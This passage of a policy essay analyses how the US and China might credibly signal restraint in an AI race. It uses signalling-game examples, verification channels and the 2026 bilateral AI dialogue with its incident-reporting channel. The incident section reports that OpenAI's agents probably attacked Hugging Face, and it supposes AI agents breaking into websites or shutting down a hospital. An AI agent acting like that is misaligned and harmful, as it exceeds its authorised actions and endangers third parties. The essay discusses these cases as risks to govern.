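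These doubts make the leader's task easier. Suppose an attack is worthwhile only if h × p is above 12.5%, where h is the chance that the leader succeeds and p is the chance that the laggard is then trampled. A laggard that is certain of the leader's success will attack unless it thinks p is 12.5% or less. If it gives the leader only a 50% chance of success, it will hold back as long as it thinks p is 25% or less. A leader that wants others to believe its promise of restraint therefore has a reason to leave the size of its lead vague, since boasting about the lead makes that promise harder to believe.

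### When a promise is costly enough

Patell and Guest build on signalling games, in which one player knows something about itself that the other has to guess. In their model, the leader knows its own "type", meaning how much it would want to dominate its rivals if it could. The laggard doesn't know the leader's type and must decide whether to attack before it is too late. Before the laggard decides, the leader can sacrifice something to show that it is restrained.

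In an example with invented numbers, a leader with a decisive advantage gains 60 by using it peacefully, and an aggressive leader gains another 40 by trampling the laggard. If the laggard attacks first, the leader gains nothing, whether or not it is aggressive. The laggard loses 20 by attacking and 100 if it is trampled, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is more than 20%.

Suppose the leader tries to prove its good intentions by giving up something valuable in advance. A restrained leader would give up something worth up to 60 to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would give up something worth up to 100, because it has more to gain. The laggard therefore learns nothing from any sacrifice that a restrained leader would make. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about sacrifices that only convey information, because an aggressive state could make them, wait until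 it had its advantage and then exploit it.

A penalty for breaking a promise works better. If the penalty for trampling the laggard is more than 40, even an aggressive leader does better to keep its word, and a restrained one never incurs the penalty. The laggard still doesn't know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to, because either type would keep the promise. Political scientists call this "tying hands", and the usual example is a public promise that a government would be embarrassed to break.

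AI makes such penalties harder to design because they must still hurt after the leader has become far richer and stronger. A penalty of 50 would deter trampling worth 40 but not trampling worth 400. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally enforce a state's promises by threatening its future dealings with them, which is harder if the state no longer depends on them.

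The leader's intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Suppose Beijing is 90% sure that the current American government is restrained, but sees a 15% chance that an aggressive one will replace it before the decisive system arrives. The chance of facing an aggressive government is then about 24%, which in this example is enough for China to attack even though it mostly trusts the current government.

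Weak signals can still matter to a laggard close to its threshold for attacking. Suppose a restrained leader would make a certain pledge 90% of the time and an aggressive one 60% of the time. A laggard that initially sees a 25% chance that the leader is aggressive lowers its estimate to about 18% after hearing the pledge, and waits. A laggard that starts at 40% lowers its estimate only to about 31%, and attacks.

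Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible for the United States. They discuss hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, and they suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. A rival would want to check that these limits applied to every AI system the American government used, including secret ones. Inspectors with that much access would learn a great deal about American AI, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too.

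### What a rival would learn from each channel

Most disclosures about American AI come from companies, which can't make promises on the US government's behalf. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the companies and the state. Patell and Guest quote research that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the maker of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A company that publishes its progress may therefore raise Beijing's estimate of American capabilities without changing its view of American intentions.

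A register of the leader's computing power would give a rival a more accurate total than satellites can. Satellites already find the largest data centres, so the register would mostly add smaller ones, which an attacker would need for a complete target list. Having the complete list may not matter much if Mazarr is right that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, but sabotage at a few important sites could still cause a long delay. Meters on the chips that reported only how much computing went into training would reveal more about the leader's progress than a register would, and less about where to attack, provided both sides trusted the meters.

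An evaluator inside a laboratory can see its secrets and publish only the conclusions. METR's visit to Anthropic gave foreign governments an estimate of the company's acceleration but little that would help them copy its methods. This approach looks like the best available answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem. But METR is American and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so Beijing has reasons to distrust both organizations.

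Even partial trust in an evaluator would help. Suppose China puts the chance of an American bid for dominance at 30%, and thinks that a visiting evaluator would miss or conceal such a bid half the time. If the evaluator always clears an innocent laboratory, a clean report lowers China's estimate to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%, which is below the 20% threshold in the first section. However, an evaluator also makes alarming findings more believable, and METR's main finding was that progress had sped up. A clean report on a company would also give China no information about a government project elsewhere.

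Published safety reports are a poorer guide for foreign governments, because companies write them mainly to show that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's statement that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests may reassure American readers, but a Chinese analyst will presumably conclude that another version does not refuse them, and that the American government might be able to use it. The analyst can learn from the report that the capability exists, but not how Washington intends to use it.

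### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments have also begun to talk directly about AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place during trade talks in the United States. Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington the next day, and the White House announced that the two countries would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

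Neither the US nor China defined an incident or said which agency would run their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

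The victim would probably notice an attack like that anyway. But the government responsible could use the channel to explain that the attack came from its system and that nobody had ordered it, which might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for the start of a war. The channel would therefore do more to prevent preemptive attacks than preventive ones. The laggard would learn little about the overall gap, although a government that admits its agent got through another country's defences reveals that its AI can do so. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

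He also thinks each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. Speed would be a problem, since OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Washington could not have given a reliable explanation during that week. A government might also pass off deliberate sabotage as an accident, and a victim that suspects this will only partly believe the explanation.

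The governments have given few details since September. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two governments also agreed on common tests, each could interpret the other's published results more accurately. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

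Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This disclosed intent, but the two governments gave up little by making it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a published text, breaking the agreement would embarrass a government less. A government could also attack without breaking its terms, as long as a person gave the order.

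American policy in the same week was less reassuring. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If Mueller is right that foreign audiences trust actions over words, the chip rules probably influenced Beijing more than Bessent's account of the summit did.

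The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as planned for that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Modest talks may still suit a close race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals cut safety when they learn that they are nearly level in a highly decisive race. An exchange about accidents and testing methods need not reveal who is ahead.

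### Making a misreading less costly

Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doesn't expect promises alone to settle much, because the two countries trust each other too little, but he thinks such promises could lead to further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who try to make biological weapons with AI. Under his proposal, the United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI, and would avoid using its own AI in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others.

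His plan, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", depends most on making AI programmes and societies hard to cripple. He compares this with the Cold War, when neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate and so neither could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. A country that could ride out an attack on its AI industry would have less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

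Resilience can prevent attacks without improving anyone's information. In the first section's example, each warning from the intelligence service raised the laggard's estimate of danger to 31%, above its 20% threshold for attacking. If backups and dispersed data centres cut an attack's chance of success from 100% to 50%, the threshold doubles to 40%, and a warning no longer leads the laggard to attack, even though the service makes as many mistakes as before.

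The laggard also stops acting on the true warnings, so a leader that really wants dominance has less to fear. MAIM's supporters object to hardening AI projects partly for this reason. Making the laggard more resilient would avoid this drawback. If China could keep its power grid, government and nuclear forces working whatever American AI did, it would lose less by being behind, and accurate news of a large gap would be less frightening. But Washington is unlikely to help China build such defences while trying to preserve its own lead.

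Mazarr's plan requires the United States to be open about its policy and secretive about where its AI infrastructure is. It can do both, since a rival can believe a promise about policy without knowing where the infrastructure is. But he also wants the United States to have the best possible intelligence about Chinese AI, and China could hide and disperse its programme too. If both countries did so, each would know less about the other and depend more on its own resilience to limit the damage from mistakes.
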